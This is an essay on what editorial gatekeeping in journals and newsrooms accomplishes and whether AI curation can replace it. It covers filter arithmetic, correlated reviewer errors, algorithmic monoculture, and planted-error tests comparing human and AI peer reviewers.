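# What editorial gatekeeping did for knowledge, and whether AI curation can replace it

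## What editors and reviewers do, and the three kinds of AI curation

Editorial gatekeeping is the practice of deciding, before the public sees a piece of work, whether to publish it. Scientific journals have practised it since the seventeenth century. When the council of the Royal Society in London licensed the *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665, it required some of its members to review the text first, according to Harriet Zuckerman and Robert K. Merton's *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* (1971). Peer review, in which experts in a manuscript's field assess it and advise an editor or a conference committee, grew out of such arrangements. Newspapers developed their own system, with desk editors and copy editors.

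AI systems now do some of this work. They select the text that language models learn from, sort what people post on public platforms, and write reviews of scientific papers. AI curation is the general term for the selection or assessment of texts by AI. Editors and reviewers did several things at once, and whether AI curation can replace them depends on what those things were.

### A manuscript and a news story

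When a manuscript arrives at the journal *Science*, an editor may reject it without asking any reviewer, which is known as desk rejection. Otherwise it usually goes to the Board of Reviewing Editors, a group of several hundred outside experts who read quickly and give a score that the authors never see. The editor then uses the score to decide whether to reject the manuscript or send it to peer reviewers. *Nature* typically uses two or three, according to its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (2021), and its editors choose them so that together they can judge every method in the paper. The reviewers write reports, the authors revise, and the reviewers look again, often more than once, before the editor decides. Reviewers only advise. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) states in *Responsibilities in the Submission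 and Peer-Review Process* that a journal need not send a manuscript out for review, and need not follow the reviewers' advice if it does.

Most manuscripts never reach full peer review. Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances* covers 68,047 manuscripts submitted to *Science* between 2015 and 2019. Editors rejected 20,755 at once and another 35,447 after the board's quick reading. The remaining 11,845 went to peer reviewers, and the journal accepted 4,181, or 6% of all submissions. About 88% of rejections came before full peer review.

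In *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026) found that an author's standing and location were generally linked more strongly to the outcome of editors' screening than to that of peer review. Manuscripts from the most prestigious institutions had an acceptance rate of 11.6%, against 3.4% for the least prestigious, the University of Vermont reports. The researchers could not measure the manuscripts' quality, so the editors may have responded to famous names, to better work, or to both.

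A news story takes a shorter path. At the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*, according to copy editor Amy Kuebelbeck (Star Tribune, 2020), the reporter and a supervising editor send the story to the copy desk, where ideally two people read it in turn. They check every proper name, check that numbers and dates add up, look for unanswered questions, and write the headline. Someone also reads the page proof, and if an error still gets through, the paper prints a correction.

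News editing involves no outside expert. The nearest thing to a peer reviewer is the copy editor, who reads the story without having worked on it before. Many newsrooms have cut their copy editors. The *New York Times* eliminated its copy desk in 2017 and the *Texas Tribune* laid off its own in August 2023, as Sophia Vento reports in *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms*. Merrill Perlman, a former director of copy at the *Times*, told Vento that everyone who now works on a story has a stake in it. Anyone comparing AI with human editing in news therefore has to specify whether they mean the full copy desk or what remains of it.

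### Six jobs

The gatekeeper's most familiar job is catching errors. A copy editor might notice an impossible date, and a reviewer might find that a statistical test does not support the conclusion. In principle, an outsider can check afterwards whether the author or the gatekeeper was right.

Editors also choose among sound works, so they may reject work that has nothing wrong with it. A journal that accepts 6% of its submissions rejects a good deal of competent research, and ICMJE expressly allows editors to consider factors unrelated to quality, such as whether a manuscript suits the journal. The main risk in this kind of selection is choosing a weaker work over a stronger one, and people can disagree for decades about which was stronger.

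Gatekeepers also improve what they let through. In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break down the correspondence between reviewers and authors for *Nature Communications* papers from 2017 to 2024. Reviewers pressed hardest in the first round and focused disproportionately on the core claims rather than presentation. This is good evidence that reviewers try to change the substance of papers, but weaker evidence that the papers became more correct. Showing that would require a separate check of the claims before and after review.

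Publication then certifies a work for readers who cannot check it themselves. Zuckerman and Merton point out that specialists can judge papers in their own field without help, while readers from neighbouring fields depend on the referee (the older word for a peer reviewer). But a journal can certify work without checking it. ICMJE warns of "predatory" journals that charge authors a fee, accept nearly everything, and often falsely claim to conduct peer review.

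A fifth job, deterrence, happens before submission. Authors who expect a critical reader take more care. Zuckerman and Merton call this "control by anticipation" in *Sociology of refereeing*, a shorter version of their study, and credit the idea to Simon Pasternack, then editor of *The Physical Review*. The effect is plausible but very hard to observe, because there is no record of careless papers that were never written.

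The last task is to answer for mistakes, which means taking complaints, deciding whether they are justified, and publicly correcting or withdrawing the work. In medical journals, ICMJE makes the editor ultimately responsible for selecting all content. Kelly Burch notes in *What happens when a mistake is made?* that the Associated Press requires its staff to label a correction as a correction and forbids softer words such as "clarifies".

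Peer review also has side effects. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025), which analyzes ten years of records from one medical journal, finds that researchers pick up and spread new ideas from the manuscripts that editors invite them to review. This may be useful, but it is not one of the six jobs, because nobody appoints reviewers for that purpose.

### Three kinds of AI curation

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, its pretraining data, much of which comes from the web. Developers cannot read billions of pages, so many of them use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page, and leave out the pages that score low. The developers choose the examples of good text that the classifier learns from and set the cut-off score, but no person judges individual pages, and a page's author is never told the outcome. Readers do not see the resulting collection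 and encounter it only indirectly, through what the finished model writes.

AI moderation works on what people post on a platform. It can remove a post, rank it lower in other users' feeds, or attach a warning label or a note that disputes or adds to the claim. The company writes the rules, software applies them to most posts, and human moderators may take doubtful cases and appeals. Unlike an editor, a platform often publishes a post before judging it, so some readers will see a false claim before the platform acts on it.

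AI-assisted review takes a manuscript and can produce a full report by an AI reviewer (a language model, with or without tools, that writes a review), a list of suspected errors, or comments on a human reviewer's draft. People still make the editorial decision. In January 2026 ICMJE added a section to its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which requires editors and reviewers to disclose the AI tools they use. They may not upload a manuscript where its confidentiality is uncertain unless the authors explicitly permit it. Reviewers also need the journal's permission before they use AI. People remain responsible for the accuracy of anything AI writes.

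### How to tell whether a gatekeeper is any good

The two main measures of how well gatekeepers catch errors are the detection rate and false alarms. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer reports. A false alarm is either a reported error that isn't one or a sound work that a gatekeeper refuses. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer reads 100 papers, of which 20 contain one serious error each and 80 are sound.

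| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a serious error | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound papers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All papers | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the reviewer names the right error in each of the 12 cases, the detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is 8 out of 80 sound papers, or 10%, but an editor who rejected all 20 papers the reviewer flagged would be wrong about 8 of them. If only 10 of the 100 papers contained an error, the same reviewer would report 6 real errors and 9 false ones, so most of the complaints would be mistaken. A detection rate is nearly useless without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who objects to everything would detect every error.

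Journal editors differ in whether they would rather reject a good paper or publish a bad one. In Zuckerman and Merton's survey of 83 journals, the average rejection rate in 1967 was 24% in physics and 90% in history. Editors with high rejection rates seemed to follow the rule "when in doubt, reject", while those with low rates seemed to accept when in doubt. Zuckerman and Merton attributed the gap partly to how much researchers in a field agree on its standards and partly to how many pages a journal could afford to print.

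The other jobs have no such pair of numbers, and each common measure captures only a small part of them. Citations are mainly relevant to choosing. They show that other researchers noticed a paper, but publication in a famous journal itself attracts notice, so the count partly reflects the editor's decision instead of testing it. The association that Jiang and colleagues report between demanding review and later impact has a similar weakness, because a bold claim may draw both harder questions and more readers. ICMJE considers the journal impact factor, an average of citations per article, "widely misused" as a measure of quality.

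Agreement rates between reviewers are easy to misread. Zuckerman and Merton cite a study of 1,572 papers at two biomedical journals in which reviewers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper was acceptable, when chance alone would have produced 62% agreement. Even real agreement may come from correlated errors, where reviewers tend to miss the same things, and in that case adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Disagreement can be harmless when an editor has picked a statistician and a biologist to assess different parts of a paper.

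Retractions and corrections record only the errors that somebody found and an editor acted on, so a journal that looks harder for its own mistakes will retract and correct more. In news, a tally of corrections gives serious and trivial errors the same weight, and it also leans towards the trivial ones, as CJR's *New York Times public editor* (2020) illustrates. The *Times* readily corrects misspelled names. But on October 2, 2019, a fact-checker at the *Washington Post* showed that a front-page *Times* story had misdated a visit by Joe Biden to Kyiv and misdescribed what happened there. The *Times* did not correct the story until mid-November, hours after his complaint had spread widely on Twitter, and then it changed only the date. The *Times* said that nobody there had known of the earlier complaint.

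Reader ratings have the opposite defect, since they can fall when a gatekeeper does its job. Burch describes a 2023 paper by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which corrections improved readers' understanding of a story but lowered their trust in the outlet. Readers notice some of what editors contribute. Fred Vultee, a journalism researcher, told Vento that poor organisation and unasked questions bother readers far more than lapses of style. But readers mostly cannot check the facts, which is why they need certification. None of these measures captures deterrence.

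### From archives to experiments

The study of gatekeepers began with David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950), which examined the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper, whom White calls Mr. Gates. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates saved every agency dispatch he did not use and wrote his reason on it where he could recall one. He had used about a tenth of what came in. Some of the notes showed plain prejudice ("He's too Red"), and White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective, but 640 of the 1,333 reasons he tallied had to do with lack of space or the late hour. Two decades later, Zuckerman and Merton studied gatekeeping in science using the archives of *The Physical Review* for 1948 to 1956. The journal had accepted 90% of single-author manuscripts from the most eminent physicists and 73% from the rank and file. Yet outside referees recommended acceptance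 at nearly the same rate, between 58% and 60%, whether the author ranked above, level with or below them in the profession. Zuckerman and Merton took this as a sign that referees applied the same standards to everyone. The inference holds only for referees, because the journal's two editors had handled 87% of the most eminent group's papers without consulting anyone outside, and the comparison would not have revealed favouritism by the editors.

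Archives record what gatekeepers decided but seldom whether they were right, so later researchers turned to other methods. The following sections group the evidence by method, so that people and AI are compared on the same test wherever one exists. Arguments and mathematical models about when a filter helps come before the data. The next sections cover planted-error tests, in which experimenters put known errors into a paper and see who reports them, then experiments that send one paper to several reviewers, and studies that trace what became of rejected papers and of new ideas. Cases in which errors got past editors are presented alongside cases of publishing without editors. The remaining evidence concerns AI more directly: blind comparisons of human and AI reviews, the experience of conferences and preprint servers, audits of training-text filters, and studies of moderation and fact-checking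 on public platforms.

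## When does a filter improve what people know? Arguments and models

Whether gatekeeping helps depends on what readers would believe without it. Philosophers took up this question when blogs began to compete with newspapers, and it came up again when scientists began to post papers online without waiting for a journal.

### Goldman and Coady on news

In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner argued that blogs corrected errors better than newspapers. Millions of people wrote and commented on blogs, and many of them knew something about the subject. Corrections spread almost at once, while a newspaper might take weeks to print one. Posner compared this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of markets, which pool the knowledge of many people without anyone in charge.

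Alvin Goldman (2009) was less hopeful in *The Social Epistemology of Blogging*. Social epistemology is the study of how people gain knowledge from one another, and Goldman asked whether the public would end up with more true political beliefs or fewer. In a draft that the blog Man Without Qualities excerpted in 2008, he replied to Posner that bloggers took much of their news from the conventional media, so they could not claim all the credit for their corrections. He told the radio programme The Philosopher's Zone that blogs worried him only to the extent that they might replace the conventional media.

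Goldman's case for those media depends on their filters. Andrew Alexandra's 2014 review of a book by the philosopher David Coady lists the filters Goldman had in mind: fact-checkers, a rule that a story needs more than one source, and limits on anonymous sources. These leave the public better informed only if they stop a larger share of false reports than of true ones and readers can't do the same sorting themselves.

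Coady's *What to Believe Now* (2012) disputes both premises. He shows that newspapers apply their filters inconsistently, and that many reporters give two sides equal time without asking which is right. Filters also remove some truths, as Machuca (2014) explains in another review of the book, and blogs publish some of what newspapers leave out. Coady also finds Goldman's view of readers elitist, and asks why we should trust people to choose a government if they cannot tell true political claims from false ones.

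Coady's evidence about newspapers weakens Goldman's first premise without refuting it, because a filter that editors use half the time may still be better than none. The charge of elitism is less convincing, because Goldman thinks democracies work well when voters have accurate information, which is a reason to care about what reaches them. Alexandra adds that blogs let like-minded people shut out challenges to their beliefs, so a fast correction may never reach those who believed the error. Posner's own economics supports this concern. He held that most people want entertainment and confirmation from the news, so a market that gives them what they want won't necessarily give them the truth.

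Part of the dispute is about what counts as an improvement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, the philosopher Don Fallis judged Wikipedia by its reliability, how much people can learn from it, how fast they can learn it, and how many people can use it. Goldman cares most about reliability, while Coady gives more weight to the truths that readers gain.

### Publishing first and reviewing later

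In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) propose abolishing peer review before publication. Scientists would post their work online when they thought it was ready and revise it in response to comments. Journals would then curate collections of work that was already public, with help from peer reviewers.

Heesen and Bright judge each consequence of their proposal by whether science would produce more knowledge in less time. The clearest gain is speed. While a manuscript waits for reviewers, other scientists cannot build on it and may waste time repeating the work. Reviewing before publication also takes up many hours that scientists could spend on research. Heesen and Bright expect little change in how well science sorts good work from bad or detects fraud, because they find no clear evidence that the present system does these things well. They think there is too little evidence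 to judge the effect on the assurance that peer review gives outsiders, or on the chance that anonymous review gives unknown authors. They conclude that their proposal does better on some counts and that no one can presently show it does worse on any.

This conclusion depends on treating an unknown effect as neutral. If journalists and doctors rely heavily on certification, losing it could matter more than saving a few months. Heesen and Bright acknowledge this uncertainty and call for more research. They also note that parts of mathematics and physics already treat online posting as publication and still function. But journals later review much of that work, and authors who expect review may take more care.

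A reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), objects that Heesen and Bright ignore the burden of switching systems, some ways review before publication avoids bias, and the harm that publishing many more papers could do.

The philosopher Hugh Desmond discussed that last problem in 2024, though his concern was whether science would become more open and democratic. He estimates that researchers published almost 9,000 articles a day in 2023. Nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of them, so readers need shortcuts, and without journals they would turn to citation counts and search rankings. Desmond argues that both favour researchers who already have status. The most-cited 1% of authors received about 15% of all citations in 2000 and 25% in 2015, mainly because senior scientists put their names on more papers with junior colleagues. Search engines use citations and clicks to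 rank results, and only about a fifth of clicks on PubMed, the medical database, go to results beyond the first page.

Readers clearly need shortcuts. Bright and Heesen themselves write, in an essay on public intellectuals, that advantage quickly turns into greater advantage. But their proposal keeps journals as curators, and Desmond accepts that rigorous review after publication is also gatekeeping. Two questions remain in dispute: whether the check should come before or after the public can read the work, and whether selection by editors favours high-status authors less than ranking by citation counts does. Zhang and colleagues found a link between authors' standing and editors' screening, so it is far from obvious that selection by editors favours them less.

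### The arithmetic of a filter

A simple formula shows what a filter can and cannot do. Let *s* be the share of submissions that are sound, *a* the share of sound submissions that the gatekeeper accepts, and *b* the share of flawed submissions that the gatekeeper accepts. Out of *N* submissions, *sN* are sound, and the gatekeeper publishes *a* × *sN* of those. The other (1 − *s*)*N* are flawed, and the gatekeeper publishes *b* × (1 − *s*)*N* of them. Dividing the sound published work by all published work removes *N*:

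share of published work that is sound = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The ratio of sound to flawed published work equals *s*/(1 − *s*), the ratio among submissions, multiplied by *a*/*b*. A gatekeeper who accepts sound and flawed work at the same rate therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, even if they reject 94% of submissions.

Suppose a journal receives 500 sound and 500 flawed manuscripts, and accepts 40% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. Now suppose the number of flawed manuscripts submitted doubles.

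| | Before | After flawed submissions double |
|---|---|---|
| Sound submissions | 500 | 500 |
| Flawed submissions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sound papers published (40%) | 200 | 200 |
| Flawed papers published (10%) | 50 | 100 |
| Share of published papers that are sound | 80% | 67% |
| Share if the journal published everything | 50% | 33% |

The published papers get worse even though the reviewers are as good as before. To return to 80%, the reviewers would have to accept only 5% of flawed manuscripts, half the current share, while reviewing 50% more manuscripts. If the journal has room for only 250 papers and picks them at random from the 300 that pass, it also publishes about 33 fewer sound papers than before.

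The formula leaves out the 300 sound manuscripts that the journal rejected, the kind of loss Coady emphasises. How much this loss matters depends on the reader. Before the increase, someone with time for ten papers would find about eight sound ones in the journal and about five in an unfiltered archive. An expert who could read everything and spot the flaws would do better with the archive.

The values of *a* and *b* also depend on what reviewers look for. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* argues that journal review rarely prioritises checking accuracy. If so, the two rates may be close for errors that take work to find, even at journals that are good at recognising important topics.

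### Why extra reviewers may add little

Suppose a reviewer catches 29% of the errors in a paper, a figure suggested by a trial at the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewer then has a 71% chance of missing any given error. If three such reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or about 36%, so together they catch about 64%. If all three miss the same errors, together they still catch only 29%.

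Reviewers can make correlated errors without speaking to each other. Suppose half of all errors are fairly visible and each reviewer catches 58% of those, while nobody catches the other half. Each reviewer still catches 29% of all errors, but three together now catch only 46%, and adding more reviewers can never raise the total above 50%. People who trained in the same methods may share blind spots. Copies of one language model may share even more, and researchers have begun to measure how similar AI reviews are.

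Independent reviewers also raise more false alarms as a group than identical ones. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound papers, at least one of three independent reviewers will object to 27% of them, compared with 10% for three identical reviewers. An editor with several reports therefore needs to check whether each objection is right.

Counting reviewers' votes would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a theorem by the eighteenth-century French thinker the Marquis de Condorcet about groups that decide yes-or-no questions by majority. If the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to be right. If each is more likely to be wrong, a larger group does worse. Reviewers who each have a 29% chance of noticing an error are in the second case, and at least two out of three will notice it only about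 20% of the time. One good objection should therefore be enough to stop a paper, even if the other reviewers approve of it.

The theorem also matters for Heesen and Bright's proposal. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022) argue that an open crowd could sort papers better than the few reviewers a journal appoints, partly because more people would take part. That advantage shrinks if people read each other's comments before judging a paper, or trust the author's reputation instead of judging it themselves.

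Even when judges are independent, giving more weight to the better ones can make the group more accurate than giving everyone an equal vote. The encyclopedia gives the example of two weather forecasters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time. Weighting each forecaster by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right, raises this to 92.7%. An editor could weight human and AI reviews in a similar way, but would need to know how accurate each reviewer is.

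### When every gatekeeper uses the same tool

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied shared errors across organisations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each employer ranks the applicants, with some mistakes, using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. One employer, chosen at random, hires its top-ranked applicant, and the other then hires the highest-ranked remaining applicant on its own list. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both employers use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

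Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall. They considered two employers competing for the same candidates. However accurate the employers' human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each employer would gain by using, whatever the other did, but if both used it, they would together hire weaker people than if both had used their evaluators. The proof assumes that rankings approach the truth as accuracy rises. It also assumes that the employer who chooses second hires better people with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and hires better people when the rival's ranking is less accurate. Some standard models of noisy rankings meet these conditions.

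The effect appears even with two journals and three manuscripts, worth 3, 2 and 1 points. Each journal publishes one. In this example, every pair of manuscripts in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for each journal's editors and by 0.46 for a shared AI tool. The editors then put the best manuscript first 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the tool. Each journal gains by adopting the tool, whatever the other does. Yet if both adopt it, the two published manuscripts are together worth 4.47 points on average, compared with 4.48 if both keep their editors. The best manuscript goes unpublished 12.7% of the time instead of 11.6%, because the journals no longer have a second, independent ranking that could correct the tool's mistake.

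The loss in this example is tiny, and an accurate enough tool would remove it. With a factor of 0.4, the tool would put the best manuscript first 64% of the time and raise the total to 4.54 points. The theorem shows that harm is possible, so finding out whether a particular tool does harm requires measuring its accuracy and how many gatekeepers share it.

Academic publishing also differs from the model because authors can submit rejected work elsewhere. Suppose they try up to three journals like the earlier one, which accepts 40% of sound and 10% of flawed manuscripts. If the journals judge independently, 78% of sound manuscripts and 27% of flawed ones are eventually published. If all three use one tool that always gives the same verdict on a given manuscript, the figures stay at 40% and 10%. With equal numbers of sound and flawed manuscripts, the shared tool raises the sound share of published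 work from 74% to 80% but roughly halves the amount of sound work published.

### When good writing is cheap

Gatekeepers who read quickly cannot check everything, so they rely partly on clues such as clear writing. A clue is useful only if it is more common in good work than in bad. Suppose that half of all manuscripts report careful research, and that 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones are well written. A well-written manuscript then has an 80% chance of being careful. If a language model makes 90% of both groups well written, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any manuscript, so good writing no longer helps gatekeepers identify careful research.

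Faster writing can also change who submits. Suppose publication is worth 1,000 hours of work to an author, and a manuscript takes 100 hours to write. An author with a 5% chance of acceptance expects to gain only 50 hours' worth, so has no reason to write the paper, while an author with a 40% chance expects to gain 400 and will submit. If AI cuts the writing time to 10 hours, both will submit. The new submissions therefore come mainly from authors who expect rejection, much like the doubling of flawed manuscripts in the table.

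AI can also help authors who write in a second language, since editors who relied on style probably turned away some of their sound work. Whether the change improves what gets published depends on whether gatekeepers find a better sign of quality than style, such as shared data or code that a reviewer can run.

### Predictions

If Goldman is right about filters, gatekeepers should accept sound work much more often than flawed work. Reviewers should find a good share of planted errors without raising many false alarms, and rejected papers should turn out worse on average than accepted ones. If Heesen and Bright are right, fields that publish first should correct their errors at least as well as fields that review first, and outsiders should be no more misled. Desmond's argument implies that attention will depend more on authors' status where there are no formal gates.

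The models predict that several copies of one AI system will find few errors that a single copy misses. They also predict that a human and an AI reviewer who miss different errors will find more together than two similar reviewers. A tool that performs well at one journal could still reduce how much sound work gets published if every journal adopts it. If good writing is no longer a sign of sound work, well-written manuscripts should be less likely to be sound than they were before language models became common, and gatekeepers who still favour good writing should be accepting more flawed work.

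## Planted-error tests of human and AI reviewers

In a planted-error test, experimenters put known errors into a paper, give it to reviewers, and count how many of those errors the reviewers report. Because the experimenters know which errors they planted, they don't have to debate what a perfect reviewer would have found. Researchers were running these tests on people by the 1990s and now run them on language models, so this is one of the few tests that both human and AI reviewers have taken.

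### What human reviewers catch

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known test on people at the *BMJ*, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They studied how 607 of the journal's reviewers handled three papers about clinical trials. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a journal had already accepted each paper before the experimenters added nine major and five minor errors to it. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

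Individual reviewers differed widely from these averages. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors. It would have been at most about 1.4 if all the reviewers had been equally good and had caught each error independently, so some must have been much more careful or more expert than others.

Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed it out, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to count on reviewers to spot most major errors, especially errors in the context of a study, such as a weak reason for doing it.

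A detection rate of 30% is more alarming if bad papers contain few errors. A reviewer who has an independent 29% chance of catching each of nine errors will catch at least one of them 95% of the time, which may be enough to stop publication. If the paper has only one serious error, the chance is 29%. Some reviewers may also have stopped listing faults once they had enough to justify rejection, but that can't fully explain the low rate, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors.

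The *BMJ* trial was mainly a test of training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes three groups of reviewers: one attended a workshop, another worked through a self-teaching package, and a control group did neither. According to ASAPbio, a non-profit concerned with scientific publishing, both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concludes from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection. An older analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the overall quality of their reports, though results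 differed between the trials.

In two tests from 1998, reviewers missed most of the errors planted in a manuscript. Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper, and 221 *BMJ* reviewers found two of them on average. The number found did not depend on whether reviewers knew who the authors were or had to sign their reports. William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied caught about a third of the errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites these figures in arguing that human review detects fewer errors than people assume.

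Reviewers in computer science have not done better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) notes that only one of 79 human reviews at a major machine-learning conference identified an inserted flaw.

### The *BMJ* test repeated with AI

In October 2026, researchers extended the *BMJ* test to 15 language models and posted the results on the preprint server medRxiv. The weakest model found 53% of the planted errors and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* Human reviewers found 27% in this comparison, slightly below the averages above. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript, compared with about 108 minutes for untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial.

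This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of human and AI reviewers. Memorization is an unlikely explanation for the models' results. Their training data may have included the 2008 article, which discussed the planted errors, but detection reached 99% on newer papers. The best current models find far more methodological errors in clinical trial reports than a typical human reviewer does.

### Tests on other kinds of paper

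Outside clinical trials, the results vary much more. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set proved too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting a key passage instead of inserting a mistake. The best of eleven systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, caught 71. The worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30.

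Together the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while combining different models found many more, as expected from the argument about correlated errors. But even different models miss some of the same errors. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, at the rates Litvak measured, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

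The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed the details of one paper's preregistration (a public record of the research plan, made in advance) and its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a more elaborate test of twelve systems, using 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general problems such as a mismatch between methods and results, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, divides the work among several models and checks claims with algebra software,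 computer code and the cited papers. It caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% and 81%.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar figure across eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. Their best combination of model and program, GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the planted errors. OpenAIReview goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. Six models used in the same program caught 83.3% between them.

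Other researchers report much weaker performance. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published that year in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. Four models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Two models that can read both text and images caught 12.1% of the errors. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered papers so that their results no longer supported their conclusions, and found that this had no significant effect on several AI systems' reviews.

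Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, looked at how much each error mattered. They used a language model to map the claims and supporting evidence in 257 machine-learning papers, then planted 1,164 contradictions at various distances from the main claims. Their system, which reads a paper three times before writing a review, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in the main claims and a smaller share of those further away.

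| Test | Reviewers | Planted errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 people | 8 in one paper | 25% on average |
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 people | 10 in one paper | about 33% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 418–522 people per paper | 9 in each of 3 papers | 29–33% on average |
| *BMJ* test extended to AI, 2026 | 15 models | methodological errors in clinical trial papers | 53–96% |
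| Litvak, 2026 | 11 AI systems | 100 in 10 papers | 30–71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, 2026 | 12 AI systems | 357 in 30 papers | 1–81% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | AI systems with various models | four kinds, in 24 papers | 12–72% |
| Hamroun, 2026 | 4 models | 1 in each of 200 papers | 17–61% |
| Alharbi, 2026 | 2 models | 145 in 55 papers | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify |
| Teo and colleagues, 2026 | 1 AI system, four reviews per paper | contradictions in main claims | over 70% |

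The rows are not strictly comparable. The human figures are averages over hundreds of individuals, while most AI figures are ranges from the worst system to the best. Teo and colleagues counted an error as caught if any one of four reviews mentioned it, which raises the rate. The human reviewers were writing ordinary reviews for an editor and had reason to mention only the most important problems, whereas some AI systems had instructions to list every problem they could find. Apart from the *BMJ* rows, no two tests used the same papers or errors.

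### Why the AI results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. Two small open models built for reviewing caught less than 3%, even in machine learning, the field they were designed for. One of them had trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, so learning to write like a human reviewer evidently does not teach a model to find errors. Alharbi's poor results also come from relatively weak models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, so they are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

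The models Hamroun tested were current in October 2026, so their age does not explain the results. The task may matter more. Hamroun asked for complete peer-review reports, and a model writing a general report may focus mostly on novelty, clarity and further experiments.

Instructions can affect error detection as much as the choice of model does. Alharbi raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2% by telling the models to check claims against the results, tables and figures. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced their one-sentence request with 978 lines of instructions, Gemini's detection rate on the machine-learning papers rose from 11% to 51%. They also gave both prompts to Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and open files. With the short prompt, it ran no code and caught 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check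 the papers' figures and caught 61%.

Tools help when they supply something the model lacks. With the long prompt, the ability to run code raised Claude's detection rate in astrophysics from 55% to 71% for mathematical errors and from 79% to 91% for numerical errors. Citation errors were harder to detect in astrophysics, where Skepthical, which must open the cited papers, caught 47% and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have fetched the papers but never did. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned enough of that literature to detect many false citations.

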